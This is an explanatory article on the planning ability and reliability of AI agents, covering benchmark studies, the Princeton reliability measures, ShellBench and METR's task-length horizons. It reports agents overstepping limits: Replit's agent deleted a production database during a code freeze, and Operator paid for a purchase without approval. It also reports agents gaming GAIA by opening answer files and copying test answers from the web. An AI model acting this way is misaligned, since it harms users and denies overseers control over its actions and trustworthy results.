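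The prompt told the models to provide only the plan, which left Gemini little room to express doubt. The study therefore doesn't show whether Gemini could have identified its own failures. It measured how often a model fails when it does as it is asked, and many people use agents that way.

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) examined whether a model declines to answer as its success rate falls. The researchers renamed a growing share of the vocabulary in Blocksworld problems. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40% with everything renamed, but the model never declined to give a plan. Its answers contained more malformed and disallowed actions instead. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro needed substantially more reasoning text for renamed problems, so the limit of 2,048 tokens per answer may explain part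 of the fall in valid plans, but it doesn't explain why the model kept answering.

Holding back the hard problems doesn't fully solve this either. Debnath and colleagues used a decades-old heuristic from classical planning to rank problems very accurately by the length of their shortest plans. But when they tried to decide whether to send each problem to the language model or to a planner, the choice of difficulty score mattered less than having a record of that model's successes and failures. A company would have to collect this record on its own tasks, which again requires a way to check the plans.

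### From puzzles to open tasks

Few jobs are as fully specified as the competition problems. In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues consider a formal plan for a conference trip in which language-model agents make the bookings. An agent may misreport a booking's status or make different choices from one run to the next, and there may be no flight at the planned time, so the plan has to allow for replanning. Writing in 2026, they still advise against giving such agents long tasks without a planner to direct them.

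Someone also has to state the problem formally. *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning* (2026) describes using language models to write the PDDL files for planning chemical synthesis. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 all had a 100% success rate when the researchers split the translation into stages, but every model scored zero when it had to translate raw chemical notation directly into PDDL.

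ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives players no rules or instructions, so they must work out both the controls and the goal. People have solved all the games. Skill at planning with written rules evidently did little to help Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best planner among the models in the competition study. It scored 0.37% when the test came out in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

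ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* traces how two other models failed. They typically noticed what an action did but didn't infer a general rule from it. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions despite its wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered. Clearing the first level was therefore poor evidence that the model had learned the game.

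The strongest models have since closed this gap. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, in which the model chooses what notes to carry forward. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 98.6% at the same effort setting in a harness that also preserved its reasoning between requests. With that harness, it also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Cheaper models still score much lower. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, scored 2.8%.

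Language models, then, can sometimes plan without being given the rules. But the games are still deterministic and have definite goals, as ARC Prize points out, and good results on them don't carry over to every kind of puzzle. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes planning tasks in which models act on pictures, for example by rotating pipes until they connect or moving plugs until no ropes cross. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 49.8% of these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4.2%. People scored at least 83% on every task in an earlier version of the test. Some of the failures may come from misreading the pictures, since GPT-6 Astra also correctly answered only 59.5% of the questions that required no planning.

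In many real tasks, the agent lacks information it needs. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on finding a coin in a nine-room building. The models knew which room held the coin but not how the rooms connected. Some planned only as far as they had seen, and others assumed the missing connections and planned all the way to the coin. The two approaches found the coin about equally often, but assuming connections led to far more failed moves.

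The researchers also gave accurate statistics to the models that made assumptions, for example that one room lay west of another 83% of the time. This cut calls to the model by around 40% compared with the cautious approach. But models that wrote PDDL files entered the likely connections almost as if they were facts. That did little harm here, because the statistics were accurate and a failed move left the agent where it was. A booking agent that treats "most fares include a bag" as a fact may buy the wrong ticket.

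People sometimes leave details out of the tasks they give agents. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses on 48 practical tasks. It ran each task with full instructions and with parts of them vague or missing.

| Missing from the instructions | Completed the task | Completed it within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% |
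| The goal | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Constraints on what the agent may do | 77.5% | 0.0% |

The zero is harsh, because nobody had told the agents the rules they broke. It still suggests that people should not expect an agent to infer an unstated limit. The agents completed the work as often as before, so someone who checked only the result would see a success. The low score for missing goals is also partly a product of the test, because some agents sensibly stopped to ask what the user wanted and the researchers never replied. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering those questions would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6%, still less than half the rate with full instructions. In three of the four harnesses, agents asked for clarification in only about one in ten of the runs with vague or missing instructions.

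The ranking of the models also changed. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best with full instructions, but they came fourth and fifth out of five when the instructions had gaps. A company that chose a model by its score on fully specified problems could end up with one that does poorly when instructions are incomplete.

By allowing only one answer, the competition study may understate what agents can do, since an agent can see an action fail and try something else. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) shows how much this can help a model that controls simulated robots. When the researchers allowed up to ten times the usual number of steps, GPT-6 Astra's success on RoboDojo, a test of handling objects, roughly tripled to 81.9%.

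Retrying depends on detecting the failure and being able to undo it. GPT-6 Astra often had difficulty detecting whether an action had worked, and it couldn't reliably recover from irreversible mistakes. In a prototype test where the simulated world kept moving while the model reasoned, some of its observations were outdated by the time it acted. It could also lose track of its own changes, such as a refrigerator door it had left open. On physical robots, safety constraints and mechanical limits prevented the researchers from simply allowing more attempts.

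## The case that reliability lags behind ability

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit, whose customers build software by describing what they want, deleted a production database. The deletion violated the agent's instructions and happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the live system. Replit's chief executive apologised. Press reports quoted the agent's statement that it had made a "catastrophic error in judgment", but a model's account of its behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it.

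Earlier that year OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, spent $31 on a dozen eggs without getting confirmation from its user, a Washington Post journalist.

Where the fault lay in these two cases is debatable. The model requested an action it should not have, but the software around it carried the action out. An instruction in a prompt only makes a forbidden action less likely. If the software had denied the model permission to delete the database and held the payment until the user approved it, neither failure could have happened.

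A third case concerned legal responsibility for a chatbot's mistake. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, but the airline refused the discount because its policy ruled out claims after travel. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's arguments that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that the customer should have checked elsewhere, and ordered the airline to pay damages. The chatbot only gave information, so it wasn't an agent in the sense used here, but a company that lets an agent issue refunds can hardly expect more lenient treatment.

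Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University use these incidents to argue that a good average score on a test doesn't show how a system will behave in use. They also say their own measurements could have revealed the weaknesses of the Replit and OpenAI agents before release, but they made this claim in hindsight and didn't test either product. News stories also don't show how often agents fail, because they don't cover the purchases that go well. Supporting a general claim about reliability requires running many agents on the same tasks many times, as the Princeton group did.

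### What the Princeton group measures

The group's definition of reliability, borrowed from safety-critical engineering, has four parts.

Consistency means the agent behaves the same way under the same conditions. An airline's agent is inconsistent if it approves a refund request on three attempts and denies the identical request on two. Robustness means performance stays steady when conditions change in ways that shouldn't matter, such as when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Predictability means the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded. Safety, in the narrow sense used here, means failures do limited harm.

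The researchers turned these concerns into twelve measures, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). In the table, *p* is the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task, *c* is its stated confidence, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

| Dimension | What it captures | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on every run | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks |
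| | Same kinds of action; same order of actions | 1 − average difference between pairs of runs (two measures) |
| | Same cost | exp(−average of standard deviation ÷ mean, over money, time and calls) |
| Robustness | Tool faults; changed data formats; reworded requests | Accuracy under the change ÷ ordinary accuracy, capped at 1 (three measures) |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate, over groups of runs with similar confidence |
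| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| | Both together (the Brier score) | 1 − average of (c − y)² |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Severity | 1 − average weight of the worst violation, over tasks with a violation |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability (measured by the Brier score). The researchers leave safety out of this average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still score well. They report safety separately, as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its expected severity.

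Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues say this definition can't yet be applied to agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, what range of requests an agent will meet, or what conditions it should be able to handle. They call their measures a working substitute, so a score of 0.87 does not represent an 87% probability. They compare the measures to the defect counts that software engineers kept before they had formal models of reliability.

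### Two agents with 80% accuracy

Suppose two booking agents each attempt the same five tasks five times. The steady agent always completes the same four tasks and always fails the fifth. The erratic agent completes each task in four of its five attempts. Both have an accuracy of 80%.

For the steady agent, *p* is 1 on four tasks and 0 on the other. Since (2 × 1 − 1)² and (2 × 0 − 1)² both equal 1, its outcome consistency is 1. For the erratic agent, *p* is 0.8 on every task, so its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.6² = 0.36. A task that an agent always fails scores as high as one it always completes, which is reasonable because a company can plan around failures it can foresee.

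Two other common measures separate these agents more intuitively. A test's pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in *k* attempts, and pass^k is the share that it completes on all *k*. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then for one task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
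| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| pass@3 | 80% | 99.2% |
| pass^3 | 80% | 51.2% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 32.8% |

Here each of the erratic agent's independent runs has an 80% chance of success. Its pass@3 score is almost perfect, and that is the right measure if something can pick out a successful attempt, as a test suite can for code. Pass^k is much more relevant to an airline whose customers each get one attempt.

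Four readers pointed out a mistake in the Princeton group's first formula for outcome consistency. It scored a task 0 unless all five runs had the same outcome, so a task completed four times out of five counted as no more consistent than one completed three times. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the public page for the group's current results, uses the corrected formula, so its outcome consistency figures aren't comparable with older ones.

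Even the corrected score is somewhat too high when there are only a few runs. An agent that succeeds or fails at random, like a coin toss, should score 0, but its expected score over five runs is 0.2 because the results tend to lean one way by chance.

### Fifteen models, two tests

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). Each ran as an agent on two existing tests, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, calculation or reading files, and people typically answer over 90% of them correctly. In τ-bench's airline customer service tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as mistakes in the answer key, so the Princeton group used only the other 26.

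Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero. To test robustness, they had GPT-4o write five new versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In one example, a formal question about the population of the French capital becomes "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". They also introduced faults such as timeouts into a fifth of tool calls, and changed the format of dates, times and field names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the record of the run for broken rules.

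While checking the test software for GAIA, the researchers found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers, could tell from file names which test they were taking, and in many cases went straight to copies of the test on the web. An agent that looks up the answers will seem both accurate and very consistent, so these leaks could have distorted either measure. The final results come from a version of the software that fixes them.

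Removing the faulty τ-bench tasks raised accuracy for all the agents. It also noticeably improved calibration, because an agent that is confident in a correct solution looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve.

### What has improved

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than the models they replaced but no more reliable on GAIA. Models from the three companies studied had similar reliability, so the problem doesn't seem to come from one company's methods.

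These five of the 15 agents on the tracker show how loosely the measures are connected:

| Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

The four most accurate agents are also the four most reliable, so accuracy and reliability tend to rise together. But the most accurate agent isn't the most reliable, and an agent that completes about a quarter of its tasks scores higher for reliability than one that completes half. The least accurate agent is more consistent than most of the others, largely because it nearly always fails.

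How far reliability lags depends partly on how the gap is measured. From the bottom agent in the table to the top one, accuracy rises by around 60 percentage points and reliability by less than 0.2. The gap is much smaller when measured by how much the shortfalls shrink. The failure rate falls by about 70%, and the shortfall from perfect reliability falls by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13. The overall reliability score also has little room to improve in robustness, one of its three parts, because no agent scored below 0.84 on it.

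Agents also scored well on robustness to tool faults, but the test was mild. In the published pseudocode, the software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so with a 20% fault rate the agent sees an error on about 2% of calls. High scores are therefore not strong evidence that an agent could handle a serious outage.

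Rewording the request reduced agents' accuracy more than breaking their tools did. On the tracker, agents kept between 76% and 96% of their usual accuracy when the wording changed, and the agent with the best overall reliability kept 84%. The effect was worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few sensible actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does little damage, whereas an agent on the open web may start a different search and build on it. This sensitivity to wording fits the sceptics' finding that GPT-4's planning depended on familiar names, though rewording hurts current models far less than renaming hurt GPT-4.

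Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Agents were better at choosing the same kinds of action on each run than at taking them in the same order. Costs also varied from run to run, especially on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones and sometimes less so, perhaps because they can find more ways to attempt a task. Models that reason at length before acting were generally more reliable than those that don't, but their accuracy also improved faster than their reliability.

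Calibration has clearly improved, with Claude models doing best, but discrimination, which measures how well an agent's confidence separates successes from failures, has not kept up. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and completes 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell which tasks failed. The most accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.54 on discrimination, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On τ-bench, most agents' confidence did not help distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

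On safety, the newest models broke rules much less often. Compliance ranged from 0.67 to 0.99, and the most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The researchers describe most violations as low or moderate in severity, but their labels are lenient. They told GPT-4o to rate errors from 0 to 10 and to use 6 to 8 for high severity, such as exposing personal data, but then counted scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium when they calculated the severity measure. A company might not realize that a "medium" violation can include a leak of customers' details.

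### Everyday tasks in late 2026

The models in the Princeton study are already dated. *ShellBench*, a test released in November 2026, covers several of the latest ones and also repeats every task. The OpenClaw Foundation, a non-profit that develops an open-source agent harness, created it with several partners. They sorted more than 10 million requests to personal assistants into groups and built 100 tasks from the patterns they found. A typical task has a request of about 43 words and a workspace of 188 files, including outdated records, near-duplicates and sometimes a phishing email.

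Koc (2026) reported in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of attempts. It passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 48.8% all three times. In *ShellBench*, a December revision, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) increased the number of models from 12 to 19 and the number of attempts to 84,600, and GPT-6 Astra still ranked first.

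| | Single attempts passed | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| Average of all pairings of model and harness | 42.9% | 59.9% | 26.5% |

GPT-6 Astra falls between the steady and the erratic agent. It passed about half the tasks on all three attempts, failed a quarter on all three, and passed the remaining quarter on only some attempts, with a success rate close to 50% on those tasks. If every attempt had had the same 62.5% chance of success, it would have passed only 24% of tasks on all three attempts.

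These figures are also enough to calculate the Princeton group's measure of outcome consistency. A task passed once or twice in three attempts scores (1/3)², or about 0.11, and a task passed every time or never scores 1. On average, GPT-6 Astra scores 0.77 and the average pairing scores 0.70. Astra is almost 20 points more accurate than the average pairing but only 0.07 more consistent, which supports the Princeton group's view with evidence from newer models and different tasks. These scores can't be compared with those on the tracker, because agents tend to score higher on this measure with three runs than with five.

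Some of the inconsistency may come from the grading. For 90 of the tasks, a language model decides whether an attempt meets each requirement, and an attempt that misses any requirement fails. The grader was GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also tested and came third. When people checked a sample of its decisions, they agreed with 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails. As Koc acknowledges, the grader judged each run only once, so an agent could submit equally good work three times and still pass only twice.

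The pass rates also reflect strict requirements. One task asks the agent to choose a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right one, but only 220 passed, and 518 failed only because they didn't name the files that supported the choice. A user who wanted somewhere to eat would have been happy with nearly all of these answers, though one who had to justify the expense might not have been. The 62.5% is therefore the rate at which GPT-6 Astra did everything a task required, and it was probably useful more often than that.

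Other failures would matter to almost anyone. Of the attempts that met every correctness requirement, 11.2% broke a safety requirement, for example by including private information in a reply. Koc and colleagues don't grade how serious these failures were, so the figure doesn't show how often harm occurred.

The set-up also made a large difference. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 50.5% of attempts at its lowest effort setting and 66.4% at its highest. For the five strongest models, changing the harness typically moved the pass rate by 9.6 points, slightly more than changing the model did. The OpenClaw Foundation had a stake in the comparison of harnesses because one was its own, but that one came third of five, and the five averages were within 2.5 points of each other.

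### Would enough accuracy settle the matter?

Rabanser and colleagues agree that a perfect agent would be consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence every time. But they say this argument for simply raising accuracy has little bearing on current agents, which are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

The formula for outcome consistency makes the objection stronger than that reply suggests. If an agent's overall accuracy is *a*, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)², the score it gets when its failures are spread evenly over all tasks. This minimum is only 0.36 at 80% accuracy, which leaves a wide range of possible consistency scores, but it rises to 0.96 at 99% and above 0.99 at 99.9%. A very accurate agent therefore has to be consistent, though no accuracy short of 100% limits how bad the remaining failures are, and a high average doesn't help a user find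 them.

In *New Paper*, a post introducing their research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that agents working unattended where the stakes are high would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a concern. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to get there. They expect each tenfold cut in the failure rate to be as hard as the one before, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take about as much effort as going from 90% to 99%.

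This is a prediction, and they acknowledge reasons it could be wrong. Reliability could improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. A straight line through the reliability scores in their early results would have reached 100% in about three years. They think a straight line is the wrong model, and they are probably right, since scores with a ceiling usually flatten as they approach it. But the data can't yet show whether agents will follow the pattern they expect.

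Another objection is that consistency isn't always worth having. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be of little use, and an agent that can reach its goal by several routes may cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest that the score leave out measures of whether an agent takes the same route each time where variety is harmless. They include these measures by default because an agent that always works the same way is easier to audit.

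The route measures also don't distinguish harmless variation from dangerous variation. Suppose an agent booking a flight to Oslo normally searches for fares, reads the baggage terms, checks the seats and pays. On one run it checks the seats before reading the baggage terms, which makes no difference. On another it pays immediately after the search and reads the terms afterwards, which could cost the traveller the price of a ticket. All three runs contain the same four actions, so they count as identical in the kinds of action taken. The measure of order counts how many insertions, deletions and replacements turn one sequence into the other. Each altered run is two such changes away from the normal one, so both score 0.5. A company that wants its agent to pay last would do better to test for that directly.

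The evidence is also narrow. The Princeton group used two tests, with one harness for each, and acknowledges that other harnesses could give quite different results. With 26 airline tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. An agent's scores also varied substantially between the two tests, so its reliability at customer service is a poor guide to its reliability at research. Setting the temperature to zero may have made agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. *ShellBench* partly addresses the concerns about old models and a single harness, but it doesn't test rewording or measure agents' stated confidence. For the newest models, there is therefore decent evidence that repeated attempts still give different results, but much less evidence about the other parts of reliability.

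### A thousand tasks a day

The reliability an agent needs depends on human review, how many tasks it does, and how serious a failure would be. A travel company's agent, for example, might handle 1,000 bookings a day.

| Accuracy | Failed bookings |
|---|---|
| 90% | 100 a day |
| 99% | 10 a day |
| 99.9% | 1 a day |
| 99.999% | 1 every 100 days |

Whether ten failures a day is acceptable depends on what they are. Take an agent with 99% accuracy, and suppose that a member of staff can check a booking for €1 and catches nine failures in ten. The expected daily costs, with invented sums, would be as follows:

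| Cost of one failure | Nobody checks | Staff check every booking |
|---|---|---|
| €2 (a badly formatted itinerary) | €20 | €1,002 |
| €300 (a wrong ticket with no refund) | €3,000 | €1,300 |
| €50,000 (a deleted customer database) | €500,000 | €51,000 |

Checking a booking costs €1 and prevents a failure in 0.9% of bookings, so it pays for itself once a failure costs more than about €111. A badly formatted itinerary costs far less than that, so checking it isn't worthwhile. Wrong tickets cost more, and checking for them makes a 99% accurate agent a reasonable assistant. But if each failure destroyed a database, even the checked agent would be ruinously expensive. At 99.999% accuracy and with nobody checking, the expected cost would fall to €500 a day, which is roughly where the Princeton group's figures for unattended work start to make sense.

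Real failures are a mixture of all three kinds, so a company also needs to know how often the expensive ones happen.

Better discrimination would reduce the cost of checking. If an agent gave its lowest confidence to the bookings that had failed, staff could check the 100 bookings with the lowest confidence instead of all 1,000, at a tenth of the cost. With a discrimination score of 0.54, those 100 would probably contain not much more than a tenth of the failures, and staff would miss the rest.

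People fall short of 99.9% too, including on GAIA, and companies still let staff make bookings alone. One difference is that companies know from long experience what mistakes their employees make, and have set up approvals and spending limits accordingly. They still have to learn what mistakes an agent makes, and the higher the standard, the longer that takes. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, a company needs about 3,000 representative runs with no failures. For less than once in 100,000 tasks, it needs about 300,000. Koc and colleagues gave each pairing of model and harness 900 attempts. At 1,000 bookings a day, 300,000 runs would take ten months, and the company would have to restart the count if it replaced the model or the harness during that time.

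## How success falls as tasks get longer

An agent that seldom makes a mistake can still be unlikely to finish a long task, because every extra step is another chance to make one. Suppose it gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of what happened on earlier steps, and nothing repairs a mistake, so a single wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of getting all *n* steps right is then pⁿ, by the same rule that gives pass^k for repeated runs. To find how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to some level *s*, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), and so

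n = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an agent that gets 99% of steps right, the chance of finishing falls to 50% at ln(0.5) / ln(0.99), which is about 69 steps. For an agent that gets 99.9% right, that point comes at about 693 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

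Pessimists can point to the top row, where even an agent that gets 99% of steps right will probably fail a task of 70 steps. A user who needs 99% success can trust that agent with only one step. Yann LeCun's argument that errors build up as a language model produces more text rests on similar assumptions.

Optimists can point out that raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, lets an agent manage tasks ten times longer. When errors are rare, the number of steps at which an agent has a 50% chance of success is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

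Sinha and colleagues use this relationship to argue that tests made of short questions can make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't. To complete a 64-step task half the time, a model needs to get 98.92% of steps right. It needs 99.46% for 128 steps and 99.73% for 256. The first doubling in length therefore requires a gain in accuracy of 0.54 percentage points, and the second requires only 0.27.

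Both readings depend on the assumptions. If an agent notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, an error rate of 1% has the effect of 0.1%, and the 69 steps become 693. Voting among several attempts at every step can have a similar effect. But if one mistake makes the next more likely, the formula overestimates the chance of success.

### When the model already has the plan

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy per step stays constant, using a task that required no planning and no recall of facts from training. They put a dictionary in the prompt that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and state the new total. For example, if the total is 31 and the next word is worth −8, the right answer is 23.

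A turn counted as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically count against later turns. For example, a model that had 30 instead of 31 and then correctly subtracted 8 to get 22 got credit for that turn.

The researchers tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without intermediate reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without an error. Larger models completed more turns before making an error, although the task didn't require any extra knowledge they might have.

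Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, so *p* was not constant. Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations. The conversation may have become too long for the model to handle well, or the model's earlier mistakes, which were now part of its input, may have made further mistakes more likely. They call the second effect self-conditioning.

To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's previous answers with invented ones, chose what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length accounted for some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, remained almost perfectly accurate after 100 error-free turns, but their accuracy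 also fell when the history contained errors.

A plausible reason is that training teaches a model to continue a text consistently with what came before, and another wrong sum is consistent with a record full of wrong sums. An agent whose history contains three misread fares might be more likely to misread the fourth. Sinha and colleagues report that self-conditioning also occurs in agents on more realistic tests, including GAIA.

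Qwen3's thinking models, which reason before they answer, didn't show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to favor correct answers over likely continuations. Another possible cause is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, which makes the model's work on each turn more independent. The reasoning the researchers inspected didn't refer to earlier answers, and a model that doesn't use its earlier answers can't copy their mistakes.

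The experiment can't show how much each cause contributed. However, in models without reasoning, removing the earlier history also reduced self-conditioning, while telling them to check their own answers didn't eliminate it. A deployed agent can't always drop its history, because it may need a record of what it has already paid for.

Reasoning also let models handle far more steps in a single turn. Each model received a whole list of words at once, and the test measured the longest list it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 couldn't get past six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

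These models date from 2025. Addition is also a relatively easy task, because a model can add the numbers in any order and combine subtotals, whereas the later steps in a booking depend on the results of earlier ones. So, as Sinha and colleagues put it, success at the running sum is necessary but not sufficient for long tasks.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The same experiment bears on a dispute that began in 2025, when Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave thinking models increasingly large versions of puzzles. The models solved the small versions but failed completely beyond a certain size, and the researchers took this as evidence that the models' apparent reasoning was partly an illusion.

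Sinha and colleagues think the models could plan but made mistakes carrying out the plan. They point out that the models followed the right procedure for many steps, which suggests that they had the right plan. On this view, a longer puzzle gave the models more chances to make a mistake.

The Tower of Hanoi, one of Apple's puzzles, shows how steady accuracy can look like a collapse. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *d* disks takes at least 2ᵈ − 1 moves. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of moves right at every size:

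| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Four extra disks take this model from usually succeeding to almost never succeeding, although its grasp of the puzzle hasn't changed.

The running-sum experiment supports this reading, because models failed even when given the plan. One of Apple's own results also supports it. Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size, although a model that lacked only a plan should have improved.

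Still, correct opening moves are weaker evidence than Sinha and colleagues suggest. The shortest solution for a tall stack starts by moving every disk except the bottom one, which is the same task as moving a smaller stack. A model that had only memorised solutions for small stacks could therefore also begin correctly. The running-sum task shows that execution errors can cause failures like these, but it doesn't show that they caused all the failures Apple reported.

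This distinction matters when an agent has tools. A model that knows the procedure can write a short program to generate the moves, and the computer will run it without slips. If the model doesn't know the procedure, the program will be wrong.

### Measuring length in human hours

Most real tasks have no definite number of steps. Fixing a fault in a program could count as one step or fifty. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure based on this, called the time horizon. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance.

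METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where nobody has a reliable time, it uses an estimate. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its passes and failures:

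P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h*, *P* is 1/2. Setting *P* to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than *h*.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long METR's professionals take to do a task, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The professionals come to each task with little context, so two hours of their work isn't equivalent to two hours for an employee who knows the project. METR also counts only work that people couldn't easily split up and do in parallel. It would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and it wouldn't count Sinha and colleagues' long sums as long tasks either.

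METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision of the measure, put the 50% horizon at about 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a little over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released soon after, reached about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon was a little over one hour.

The 12-hour estimate is very imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and advises against taking the figure literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. None took longer than 30 hours.

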